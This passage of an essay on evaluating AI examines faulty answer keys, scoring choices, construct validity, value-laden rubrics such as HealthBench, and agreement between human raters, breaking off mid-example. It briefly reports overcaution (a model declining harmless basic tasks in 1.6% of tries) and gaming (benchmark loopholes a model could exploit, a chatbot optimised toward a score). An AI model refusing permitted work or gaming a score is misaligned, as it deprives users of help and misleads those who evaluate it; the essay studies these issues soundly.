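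Careful test makers find many such faults. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reports changing or removing some of its own tasks because of confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to collect questions that are easy for people, in groups of closely related versions. They gave each group's original question to four people and kept the 251 groups where at least three of them solved it. They then audited these and removed 115, nearly half, for ambiguous wording or pictures, inaccurate reference answers, grading problems or versions that changed the task.

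Asking more people doesn't always reveal the faults in an answer key. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people agreed with the published answers of nine benchmarks only 69.7% of the time on average. Those benchmarks were supposed to measure whether AI resembles people, so answers that many people disagree with are a poor standard. But on a question of fact, the majority can be wrong. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

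### Unrepresentative tasks

Even when the check is complete and the answer key is perfect, a score describes only the tasks in the test. Humanity's First Exam contains only questions that at least one leading AI model got wrong while the test was being built. This selection makes the test good at revealing odd weaknesses. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects that partly hide each other. But because of the same selection, the models' error rate on the test would be a poor estimate of how often they fail at easy tasks in general. The human results also cover only the original question in each group, because people did not try the other versions.

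Chandra and colleagues kept problems that agents could solve because they wanted a fair sample of research calculations. The sample is uneven in other ways, because the organizers invited physicists they knew and some fields yield more problems with verifiable answers than others. Chandra and colleagues also point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in a project, after finding a question worth asking. In their experience, AI agents are still poor at choosing questions. The score of 49 out of 50 is strong evidence of skill at calculation, but it may not be a valid measure of research ability.

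METR's first study has a similar bias because it used only issues for which developers had written tests. METR suspects that these issues may be more clearly defined than ordinary ones. Any automatic test is likely to favour clearly defined tasks, because vaguer ones are hard to score.

### Counting one try or sixteen

Even when everyone agrees which answers are right, someone has to decide how to turn them into a score. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The four versions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout, and each model tried every question six times. The usual score is the share of individual tries that succeed. Kelly and colleagues prefer to measure the probability that a model would succeed on all 16 tries if it had four at each version in a group.

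The two scores can differ widely. Suppose a model fails one of its six tries at one version and gets everything else in the group right, for 23 successes in 24 tries, or 96%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six tries at that version avoid the failure, so the model's chance of a perfect run is 33%.

The results of four of the 18 models show the same effect:

| Model | Single tries that succeed | All 16 tries succeed |
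|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Astra leads Opus by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 points on perfect runs. Sol and Carbon swap ranks between the two measures, but the gaps between them are well within the margins of error. When only one success in the 16 tries is required, all four models score between 99% and 100%.

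All these figures come from the same answers, and each suits a different user. Someone who reads every reply and can ask again loses little if the model sometimes fails, but a company that lets a model process thousands of invoices unattended needs to know how often it gets everything right.

How to score refusals is also a choice. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of its tries. Kelly and colleagues count these as failures because they think a model should not refuse harmless, basic tasks. Counting refusals as correct would raise the model's score for perfect runs from 63.0% to 67.4%. In a test of medical advice, a hospital might well give a refusal more credit than a wrong dose.

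## Turning an abstract quality into a score

A refusal is easy to spot, even if people disagree about how to score it. Helpfulness is harder to measure, because someone must first decide what makes an answer helpful. The same is true of harm, clarity and warmth. A published score for any of these qualities depends on a series of decisions that most readers never see.

### From "helpful" to a number

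Social scientists have measured democracy, ideology and media bias for decades, although nobody can observe these things directly. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that people who evaluate AI have the same problem and should borrow the same method. It has four levels:

1. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a word.
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, which connects the word to things that someone can observe.
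3. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces the numbers, such as instructions for evaluators together with a scoring rule.
4. The *measurement* is the resulting score.

Suppose a housing charity runs a chatbot for tenants and wants to know how helpful its answers are. Some staff think a helpful answer solves the problem at once. Others think it should teach tenants their rights, calm them down, or tell them frankly when they have no case. These are all ordinary meanings of "helpful", and a single answer can rarely satisfy them all.

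After some argument, the staff define an answer as helpful to the extent that it enables the tenant to take the right next step. They choose four indicators, or observable signs of helpfulness: the answer names the correct step, gives any deadline, lists the documents needed, and leaves the tenant able to say what to do next. Each is worth one point, so helpfulness is scored from 0 to 4.

The next step is to design the instrument. Housing advisers can check the first three indicators, but the fourth requires tenants. The advisers need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run will probably show that some instructions are ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear whether "within two weeks" counts as giving the deadline. Finally, the advisers and tenants apply the procedure to 200 answers and get an average of 3.1. That figure also depends on which answers the staff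 picked. If they took only questions that arrived during office hours, they may have missed people who write at midnight because their landlord has changed the locks.

Wallach and colleagues want the definition of a quality kept separate from the instrument that measures it, so that more people can argue about the definition. A tenant who knows nothing about AI can object that someone facing eviction also needs to know their chances of winning, but could do little with the code of an automatic classifier.

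AI researchers often start measuring a quality without first defining it precisely. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so the paid workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalization about a group can be a stereotype. If the charity asked evaluators to rate helpfulness from 1 to 5 without defining it, the average score would likewise mix several definitions in unknown proportions.

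### Testing the score

Validity is how far a score measures the quality that people take it to measure. One can check a word count by counting again, but there is no true value of helpfulness to compare the 3.1 with. Researchers therefore collect indirect evidence. The main tests, applied to the charity's score, are these:

- *Face validity*: do the definition and the procedure look reasonable? A colleague reads them and notices that an answer in dense legal language could earn three of the four points. This is a subjective test, and only a start.
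- *Content validity*: does the definition cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and does the instrument follow the definition? The tenant's objection about the chances of winning belongs here. So does the discovery that advisers have been taking off points for rudeness, which the definition doesn't mention.
- *Convergent validity*: do the scores agree with those from another measure that people already have reason to trust? The charity could compare them with the grades that its most experienced advisers give the same answers.
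- *Discriminant validity*: do the scores differ from measures of other qualities? If sorting the answers by length gives nearly the same ranking, the evaluators may be responding to length.
- *Predictive validity*: do the scores predict something outside the test that ought to go with helpfulness? Tenants who received high-scoring answers should miss fewer deadlines.
- *Consequential validity*: what happens when people use the score? If developers train the chatbot to raise it, the chatbot may start naming a confident next step when it ought to send the tenant to a lawyer.

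Wallach and colleagues add a seventh test, hypothesis validity, which checks whether the scores agree with what people already know about the concept. They also point out that some scores for mathematical reasoning correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. A discriminant test can reveal this problem, because that frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning.

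If tenants with high-scoring answers miss as many deadlines as those with low-scoring answers, the definition may be poor, or the advisers may have marked carelessly. To find out which, the charity could ask a second team to score the same answers under the same definition. If the second team's scores do predict missed deadlines, the definition is probably fine and the first team probably marked carelessly.

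Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the score itself. Their example is WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. Engineers can use it to track progress in forecasting methods, but a government choosing a system needs to know that better scores go with better decisions about, say, floods. Likewise, if the old version of the chatbot averaged 2.6 on the same questions, the new version's 3.1 is decent evidence that it is better but poor evidence that the charity can close its telephone line.

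### Why the definitions carry values

"Helpful", "harmful" and "clear" are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give the example of "open-minded", which describes how a person responds to new evidence and also praises them. The two parts are hard to separate because the evaluation affects which facts are relevant. For example, we can count how many readers can answer a question about a leaflet, but before calling the leaflet clear, someone has to decide which readers it should be written for and how much effort it is fair to expect of them.

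Defining "harmful" requires deciding whose losses count and what counts as a loss. Suppose a chatbot tells a sixteen-year-old where to get contraception without her parents finding out. Two people may agree about everything that will happen as a result, yet one thinks the chatbot has protected her from harm and the other thinks it has harmed her and her family. Wallach and colleagues give a subtler case, in which researchers list the kinds of phrases that demean social groups and leave out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Many people who use the word mean it kindly, but some of the people they describe find it demeaning, so the researchers take a side whether or not they include it.

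Defining "harmful" as a technical term for "contains at least one of these 500 phrases" does not avoid the value judgement, just as defining intelligence statistically did not. Parents and regulators will care about the result only if the list captures what people ordinarily mean by harm, and someone has to judge whether it does.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that value-neutral benchmarks are impossible. Designers have to choose the tasks and, if they want a single overall score, weight them. SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language understanding, averages the scores on eight tasks, which treats all eight as equally important. Tests of validity also involve values. The charity has to decide which outcome matters most for its score to predict: fewer missed deadlines, shorter phone calls or calmer tenants. Benchmarks also affect what developers build next. Money and effort go to the kinds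 of systems that already do well on popular benchmarks, so the alternatives fall further behind.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li agree with Douglas that once people have made these choices, values must not replace evidence. Their conclusion matters more for some benchmarks than for others. In a test of whether programs sort lists, almost the only value judgement is that sorting is worth testing, which few people would dispute. In a benchmark for harmlessness, nearly every item involves a value judgement. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite HELM, a broad benchmark for language models, as a good example because its designers openly described their choice of tasks as a value judgement and listed what they had left out.

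### Mixed claims

Suppose the charity now finds that shorter answers are more helpful to tenants. This is an empirical finding, and it could have come out the other way. Yet it also depends on the charity's view of what tenants need. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls such statements *mixed claims*. A claim is mixed if it meets two conditions:

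1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
2. The definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. (Prudential judgements are about what is good for a person.)

One of Alexandrova's examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being".

The philosopher Ernest Nagel hoped to keep science neutral by separating the use of a standard from its endorsement. The charity should then say only that *if* a helpful answer is one that enables the right next step, shorter answers are more helpful. Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose which definitions go after the "if", since there are too many to study them all. She also thinks that researchers learn about values as they work. Developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what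 growing up in institutions does to orphans. A philosopher who fixed the definition beforehand would not have had that knowledge. Similarly, an adviser who has read hundreds of transcripts may realize that reassurance is part of helping, because frightened tenants stop reading. Her second point seems stronger. The "if" statements could be useful even though somebody had to choose them, but it would be wasteful to ignore what the advisers have learned.

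Alexandrova sees two particular dangers in mixed claims. *Imposition* occurs when researchers build in a view that the people they study have good reason to reject. *Inattention* occurs when researchers don't notice that they are making a value judgement, like the British Treasury economist who told a colleague that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She proposes three rules against them:

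1. State the value judgements behind a measure. Sometimes one sentence is enough, such as "In this study we assume that well-being consists in a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions."
2. Check whether the finding survives if one replaces them with others that people seriously hold. If it does, the disagreement about values doesn't matter for that finding. Often it doesn't survive. A well-known study found that a high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not how they feel from day to day.
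3. If the choice does matter, make it in public, together with the people it affects.

Alexandrova's example of how to follow the third rule is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office asked the public what a measure of national well-being should include. The resulting measure combined reports of happiness and life satisfaction with figures such as life expectancy.

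These rules require more than the open criticism that Longino recommends. Alexandrova observes that research on well-being already has plenty of rival definitions, yet researchers still choose measures because they are easy to use or customary in their discipline. Stating a value judgement also only helps people notice it. The charity could print its definition on every page and still impose it on tenants who wanted something else. Alexandrova concedes that proper consultation is expensive and may not achieve much, but thinks it would be wrong not to try.

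*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, by Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, describes workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The participants helped write rubrics for how AI-generated images should show objects that matter to them, including a guide cane and a snake boat used in Keralan races. The researchers treated them as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone in their community. The rubrics are therefore better informed than a developer's guess, but other Keralans could still reject them.

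### HealthBench, a rubric written by physicians

A rubric puts the definition and the scoring rule into one document. One large public example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test how well AI systems answer health questions. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. It has 5,000 realistic conversations, and the system under test writes the next reply in each. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical benchmark, reports 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes the physicians' job as helping to define what "good" looks like in real situations.

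Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. The language model GPT-4.1 checks which criteria the reply meets. Each conversation then gets a score between 0 and 1, according to TechRound.

Under an invented rubric for answering a user with chest pain, a reply earns 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for using plain language, and loses 8 for advising the user to wait until morning. One reply tells the user to call an ambulance, but its language is technical and it doesn't ask about other symptoms, so it gets 10 of the 20 available points, or 0.5. Another reply asks about other symptoms in plain language and also scores 0.5, even though it never mentions an ambulance.

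This happens because points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another. *ClinConsensus* limits the effect with a threshold. Each of its cases has 30 criteria, and a reply that meets fewer than ten gets no credit. This stops a reply from earning credit for a few easy points, but because the rule only counts how many criteria are met, a reply could still pass while missing the ambulance criterion. A designer who considers one criterion indispensable has to fail every reply that doesn't meet it.

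Adding up points also favours long replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions and adjusts its scores for length. The adjustment is an attempt to improve discriminant validity.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether a reply met a criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a reply and a criterion, nearly all of them judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Some of the agreement is probably due to chance, because physicians marked most criteria as met.

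One might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine itself has no settled answer. For a subset of the cases, a separate group decision by physicians had already recorded what kind of uncertainty each conversation involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

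Physicians seem able to agree on how a reply should handle an open medical question. They agree less when the user leaves out needed details, perhaps because each physician fills the gap differently. A benchmark designer can add those details, but real users will still omit them. Missing details also account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the rest. Differences in how strict physicians are explain very little of the variation in verdicts. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent.

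Evaluators using a rubric therefore still have to make judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria that many conversations share as factual, procedural or normative. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, though the individual models' estimates ranged from 71% to 91%.

HTN also reports OpenAI's statement that language models "already outperform experts" at writing replies to the benchmark's examples. The scores are evidence that the models' replies met more of the criteria physicians had listed. A rubric score alone can't establish predictive validity, which here means whether patients would be healthier after reading the replies.

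### Choosing the weights

The points a rubric allots to each quality are weights, and they can decide which answer wins. Suppose evaluators score two answers from 0 to 10 on accuracy and warmth. Answer A gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, and answer B gets 7 for accuracy and 8 for warmth. B wins if the two qualities count equally, but A wins if accuracy counts twice as much as warmth.

| Weights (accuracy, warmth) | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
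|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8 | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.0 | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5 | B |

The evaluators still have the same opinion of each answer. The weights determine how much accuracy counts relative to warmth. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, one more point for accuracy offsets a loss of about 2.3 points for warmth. A poison helpline and a bereavement service could reasonably choose different weights.

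Alexandrova's second rule is easy to apply here. The two answers tie when accuracy has a weight of 0.6, and A wins with any higher weight. People who disagree about whether the weight should be 0.7 or 0.9 don't need to settle the question, because A wins in both cases. An answer that scored 6 for accuracy and 4 for warmth would lose to both A and B as long as both qualities had some weight.

The stated weights can also mislead. Suppose the evaluators dislike giving extreme marks for warmth, and score A at 6 and B at 7 instead of 5 and 8. With equal weights, A now wins by 7.5 to 7.0. Warmth still has half the weight, but it affects the result less because its marks are closer together.

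### Whether rubrics only hide opinion

A sceptic could say that 7.8 is still somebody's opinion and that the decimal only makes it look like a measurement. Alexandrova similarly argues in *Is Well-being a Number?*, on The Brains Blog, that people who design questionnaires hide their value judgements by trying to turn the philosophical problem of what well-being is into a technical one. Rubrics can hide value judgements in the same way. A buyer who sees only that one system scored 0.62 and another 0.58 can't tell that the difference may come from how many points somebody gave to plain language.

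But the opinion existed before the rubric. An evaluator who prefers answer A also weighs accuracy against warmth, but nobody can see how, perhaps not even the evaluator. Once the weights are written down, a critic can ask why one is 0.7 and work out what would happen if it were 0.5. HealthBench's criteria are public, so a patients' group that finds them too tolerant of jargon could change the points and score every system again, which would be impossible with an overall impression.

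This defence works only for opinions that are written into the rubric. If none of the physicians thought to ask whether a patient could afford the treatment, no criterion covers it, and a critic has to notice the gap on their own. Vague wording can also hide opinions. A criterion that requires an "appropriate" level of detail leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Size is another obstacle, since reading all of HealthBench's criteria at ten seconds each would take about 135 hours.

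Even an opinion that everyone can see may stay uncorrected. The patients' group can publish its own version of the scores, but developers may keep using the original to train and advertise their systems. The defence also assumes that critics will eventually agree on something better. If half of them want more weight on warmth and half want less, the rubric shows exactly what they disagree about, but they still have to decide whose weights to use.

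## What agreement between evaluators shows

People who can't agree on whose weights to use may still hope that everyone who applies a rubric will reach the same verdicts. Developers test this by having two or more evaluators mark the same outputs separately, and they treat high agreement as a reason to trust the scores. Agreement is evidence of reliability, the degree to which repeated judgements of the same output match. To tell whether it is also evidence that the verdicts are right, we need to know how often the evaluators would have agreed by chance and why they disagreed when they did.

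### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs that get the same verdict from both evaluators. If two people mark 100 answers as "good" or "bad" and agree on 90, their agreement is 90%. Two people can reach a figure that high without reading the answers if they both call nearly everything good.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

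κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each evaluator used "good" and "bad" as often as they actually did but assigned them to answers at random. Kappa is 1 if the evaluators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Here are two sets of 100 answers, each with 90% agreement between two evaluators. In each set, each evaluator alone says "good" for five of the ten disputed answers.

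| Set of answers | Both say "good" | Both say "bad" | They differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Mostly good | 85 | 5 | 10 | 82% | 0.44 |

In the evenly divided set, each evaluator says "good" 50 times. By chance, both would say "good" to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the answers and "bad" to another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the mostly good set, each evaluator says "good" 90 times. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

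The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. Of the 15 answers in the mostly good set that at least one evaluator called bad, the evaluators agreed on only 5. This is a problem for anyone who wants to find a chatbot's dangerous answers.

The lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluators were careless. Suppose each evaluator independently misjudges about 5.3% of answers, whether the answers are good or bad. If half of the answers are actually bad, the expected result is the first row of the table, with a kappa of 0.80. If only about 5% are bad, the same evaluators, working just as carefully, would be expected to produce the second row, with a kappa of 0.44. In that case, about half of the answers each evaluator calls bad are actually good. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from two benchmarks if one contains far more good outputs than the other.

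Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled at random among the answers. For the two sets above, alpha is 0.80 and 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of evaluators, even if some of them skipped outputs, and on a scale from 1 to 5 it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 3 against a 4.

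### Agreement and correctness

Evaluators can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Two people who always choose the longer of two answers will agree every time, however bad the longer answers are. Low agreement also doesn't mean that every evaluator is unreliable. If a tax lawyer and a student mark the same answers about tax and the student guesses, their kappa will be close to 0 even if the lawyer is right every time.

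When questions have right answers, low agreement between evaluators proves that somebody is making mistakes, but high agreement alone guarantees little about their accuracy. Suppose two evaluators agree on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. On each of the other ten, exactly one of them is wrong, so they make at least 10 mistakes in 200 verdicts. On the 90 where they agree, both could be right every time or wrong every time. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

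Agreement between evaluators is usually stronger evidence that they are right when they have no shared weakness, because people who make mistakes independently rarely make the same ones.

### How far professionals agree about AI work

Even experienced professionals often disagree about work in their own field. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of tasks that OpenAI built from the real work of people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists. For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by AI models and a human expert. A comparison took them over an hour on average.

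A grader's verdict counts as 1 if they prefer the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 if they call it a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 0.5 when one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. On this measure, agreement between the professionals averaged 70.8%.

That is less agreement than it sounds, because two graders who picked at random among the three verdicts would score about 56%, and two who tossed coins and never declared a tie would score 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, which they attribute to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. This is probably true, but chance also raises agreement on weak models. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, beat the human expert in only 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who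 each favoured it that often at random would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the three verdicts have an order, but both statistics have versions for ordered verdicts, which would have helped here.

Some of the disagreement may come from different priorities, since the graders considered style and layout as well as correctness. When other professionals reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's, they judged GPT-5's version better in about 23% of their ratings and catastrophic in about 3%.

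OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues stress that this is only about five points below the professionals' agreement with each other. But if chance would produce 50% to 56% agreement, the grader beat chance by only about two-thirds to three-quarters as much as the professionals did.

### Why evaluators disagree

Suppose two advisers at the housing charity disagree about whether one of the chatbot's answers is good. There are at least five possible reasons, and each calls for a different check:

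| Source | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An adviser clicks "bad" by accident | Show the adviser the same answer again |
| Unclear instructions | The guidelines don't cover an answer that gives two possible deadlines | Add a rule and have both advisers mark the answer again |
| Ambiguous item | The tenant wrote "he wants me out by Friday", which could mean a court order or a threat | Ask the tenant |
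| Differing knowledge | Only one adviser knows that the law changed last month | Show the other adviser the new law |
| Differing values | One adviser thinks a tenant with no case should hear it bluntly, and the other finds that cruel | See whether they still disagree after all the other checks |

Instructions can be unclear in ways that their writer would hardly notice. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code forbids, although the two questions amount to the same thing. The participants may have been thinking of the person who would get into trouble. Evaluators who don't know what their verdicts are for will guess, and their guesses may differ. In one survey the paper cites, most paid workers wanted more context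 about what their verdicts were for.

Differences in knowledge can look like careless mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan workers who made "errors" in labelling pictures because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects than their English translations. Demographic background also explains some disagreements, but often less than people's opinions on the topic do. For example, people's ratings of hateful posts depend heavily on whether they consider online abuse a problem.

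Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, report how often each cause came up in a small study. A team of researchers answered questions about articles in a journal of the history of philosophy, such as whether an article explicitly tried to find all the relevant sources. Their kappa was 0.71. They then talked through every disagreement and classified it:

- 62% came from inconsistency, where someone had marked two equivalent cases differently.
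- 21% came from an unclear task or guidelines.
- 10% came from differences in knowledge.
- 7% were simple mistakes.

Kappa was only 0.45 for the questions about "wide-scope" historical claims, because the team had never settled what "wide-scope" meant. Nobody reported a disagreement about how to interpret an article, but the questions were mostly about what an article contains. Evaluators of condolence notes would surely disagree about values more often.

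### The case for resolving disagreement

Oortwijn and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a sign of a badly designed or badly described task, except when researchers set out to collect different views. They note that another study accepted a kappa of 0.68 as "substantial" agreement. For an answer key that others will use to test systems, they think kappa should be 1.

In one project, people were asked how many missiles explode, and they answered "some", "most" and "all". "Some" is right if the question is about missiles that actually go off, while "all" makes sense if it is about what missiles are able to do. It is better to keep the item and specify which meaning is intended, because deleting it would waste it and a majority vote would hide the ambiguity.

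Oortwijn and colleagues propose a procedure in which evaluators first agree on definitions, then mark everything separately, compare their results and trace each disagreement to its source. They correct careless mistakes immediately. If they have to change the guidelines substantially, they mark everything again, including the items they had agreed on. Two people can give the same verdict while understanding the question differently, so a fault in the instructions casts doubt on their agreements as well.

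They tried the procedure on paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, scoring how much evidence each gave about Quine's theory of knowledge. Kappa rose from about 0.65 at the start to 1 by the end. Some disagreements were over paragraphs in which Quine was only reporting other philosophers' views, so the team added a rule that such paragraphs don't count.

The great advantage of this approach, as with writing down a rubric's weights, is that a critic who thinks Quine's reports of other people's views count can point to the rule and argue against it.

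A kappa of 1 after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same kappa among people who never spoke. One of the three evaluators had given a paragraph the top score and the other two a lower one, and in the discussion the first gave way. Oortwijn and colleagues say that argument settled the disagreement, and in this case the reason was a good one. But people who are outnumbered sometimes give way without being persuaded. A team that took no part in the discussions could test the finished guidelines by using them.

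Instructions can also hide a conflict of values. If the charity wrote "always tell tenants bluntly if they have no case", its advisers would give similar scores for bluntness but still disagree about whether it is right. Oortwijn and colleagues accept this and want evaluators to judge from a stated perspective rather than an absolute one. That is honest as long as everyone who uses the scores knows which perspective the evaluators took. The procedure also takes a lot of conversation, and Oortwijn and colleagues concede that it doesn't suit the large anonymous crowds who do much of this work.

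### The case for keeping disagreement

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) argues that developers should preserve evaluators' differing verdicts instead of replacing them with the majority's, an approach it calls perspectivism. If 30 people in 100 find a joke demeaning, a majority vote records it as harmless, and a developer who sees only the result never learns that 30 people objected.

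Cabitza and colleagues extend the idea to tasks that most people consider objective, such as medical decisions. If seven doctors would operate and three would wait, the patient would probably want to know about the three, even if waiting turns out to be a mistake.

Perspectivists also object to treating an unusual verdict as a bad one. Fleisig and colleagues point out that "bias" can mean either distance from the average or prejudice, and that developers confuse the two. An evaluator whose verdicts are far from the average may be the only one who recognizes a slur, in which case the average verdict is the prejudiced one.

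In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on how people label data for AI systems and concluded, more radically, that developers manufacture the supposedly correct labels, partly by removing dissent. They also argue that statistics like Krippendorff's alpha inherently favour consensus, because a project can reach a high score only by removing the evaluators or labels that diverge. This goes too far, since clearer instructions and more careful work also raise alpha. But people running a project that must reach a target score have a motive to drop the evaluators who disagree most, because that is quicker than rewriting the guidelines.

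Paid evaluators may also hide their disagreement. Munir and colleagues cite studies of workers in poorer countries who suppress their own view and guess "what the requester wants", because the requester may otherwise refuse to pay them. Suppose a platform rejects any verdict that differs from the majority's. The 30 workers who find the joke demeaning expect the other 70 to call it harmless, so they will do the same if they need the money. The developer then sees 100 matching verdicts and concludes that nobody minds the joke.

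It is hard to tell how common this is. Munir and colleagues add that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialized material. That would be consistent with pay influencing workers' answers, but volunteers may simply know more about the subject. Either way, when people lose money by disagreeing, their agreement is poor evidence of what they think.

One finding in the review supports both camps. In a study of social media posts from conflict zones, evaluators disagreed about hate speech in as many as 71% of cases. Munir and colleagues say that only discussion among local experts could resolve these disagreements, because it revealed context that a label omits. The disagreement carried information, as perspectivists claim, but people had to discuss it to learn what that information was, much as Oortwijn and colleagues recommend.

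### Telling a perspective from a mistake

A perspectivist who keeps every verdict will also keep those of people who clicked at random. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, think it will have limited use until it has ways to maintain quality without discarding disagreement. They list several:

- Include control items so clear that no attentive person could disagree about them, and check who gets them wrong.
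- Look at how long each evaluator took.
- Check whether an evaluator gives related questions compatible answers.
- Train evaluators before they start.

These measures identify people who aren't trying. They are less useful for deciding whether an attentive person's unusual judgment on a hard item is a considered view or a misreading. Someone also has to decide which items are clear, and people can disagree even about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

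A sincere and consistent view can also be false. An evaluator who believes that antibiotics cure colds will mark correct answers about colds as wrong, but can still pass every control item on other subjects and give the same verdicts a week later. Knowing that many patients share the belief may help in deciding what an answer should explain, but it would be a mistake to record it as one perspective on whether antibiotics cure colds.

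This example suggests that the two positions suit different causes of disagreement. Disagreements caused by slips or misunderstandings are not worth preserving, and if one evaluator lacks a fact, it is better to supply it. Perspectivism is most convincing for the differences that remain once the evaluators understand the task and have heard each other's reasons. Oortwijn and colleagues would want to specify the task further until these disappear too. But if the purpose of the output leaves the matter open, as "comfort the family" does, further specification only replaces the evaluators' values with those of whoever writes the guidelines.

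If evaluators resolve their disagreements before recording them, a confident majority may talk a well-informed minority out of its view and leave no record of it. But evaluators in the procedure already mark everything separately before they compare, so a project could publish those original verdicts alongside the final ones and the reasons for each change.

### When more than one rating is defensible

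An evaluator may find more than one rating of the same output reasonable. For example, they may think that "yes" and "no" are both fair answers to whether a sarcastic reply is harmful, depending on how one understands "harmful". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks hide it because they are forced-choice, meaning the evaluator must pick exactly one rating. A task can instead ask for a *response set*, in which the evaluator ticks every rating that seems reasonable.

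Forcing evaluators to choose one label can hide whether they disagree. If ten evaluators all think that both "harmful" and "harmless" are defensible and pick one at random, they might well split five to five. Ten others would split the same way if five were sure that the reply is harmful and five were sure that it is harmless. Response sets, which record every label an evaluator finds defensible, would show that the first ten have the same opinion and that the other ten are in real conflict.

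Indeterminacy also causes trouble when developers choose an AI judge by checking how often its ratings match people's. Suppose people rate 100 replies. On 60 of them only one rating is defensible. On the other 40 both are, and people who have to choose say "harmless". A developer compares two judges:

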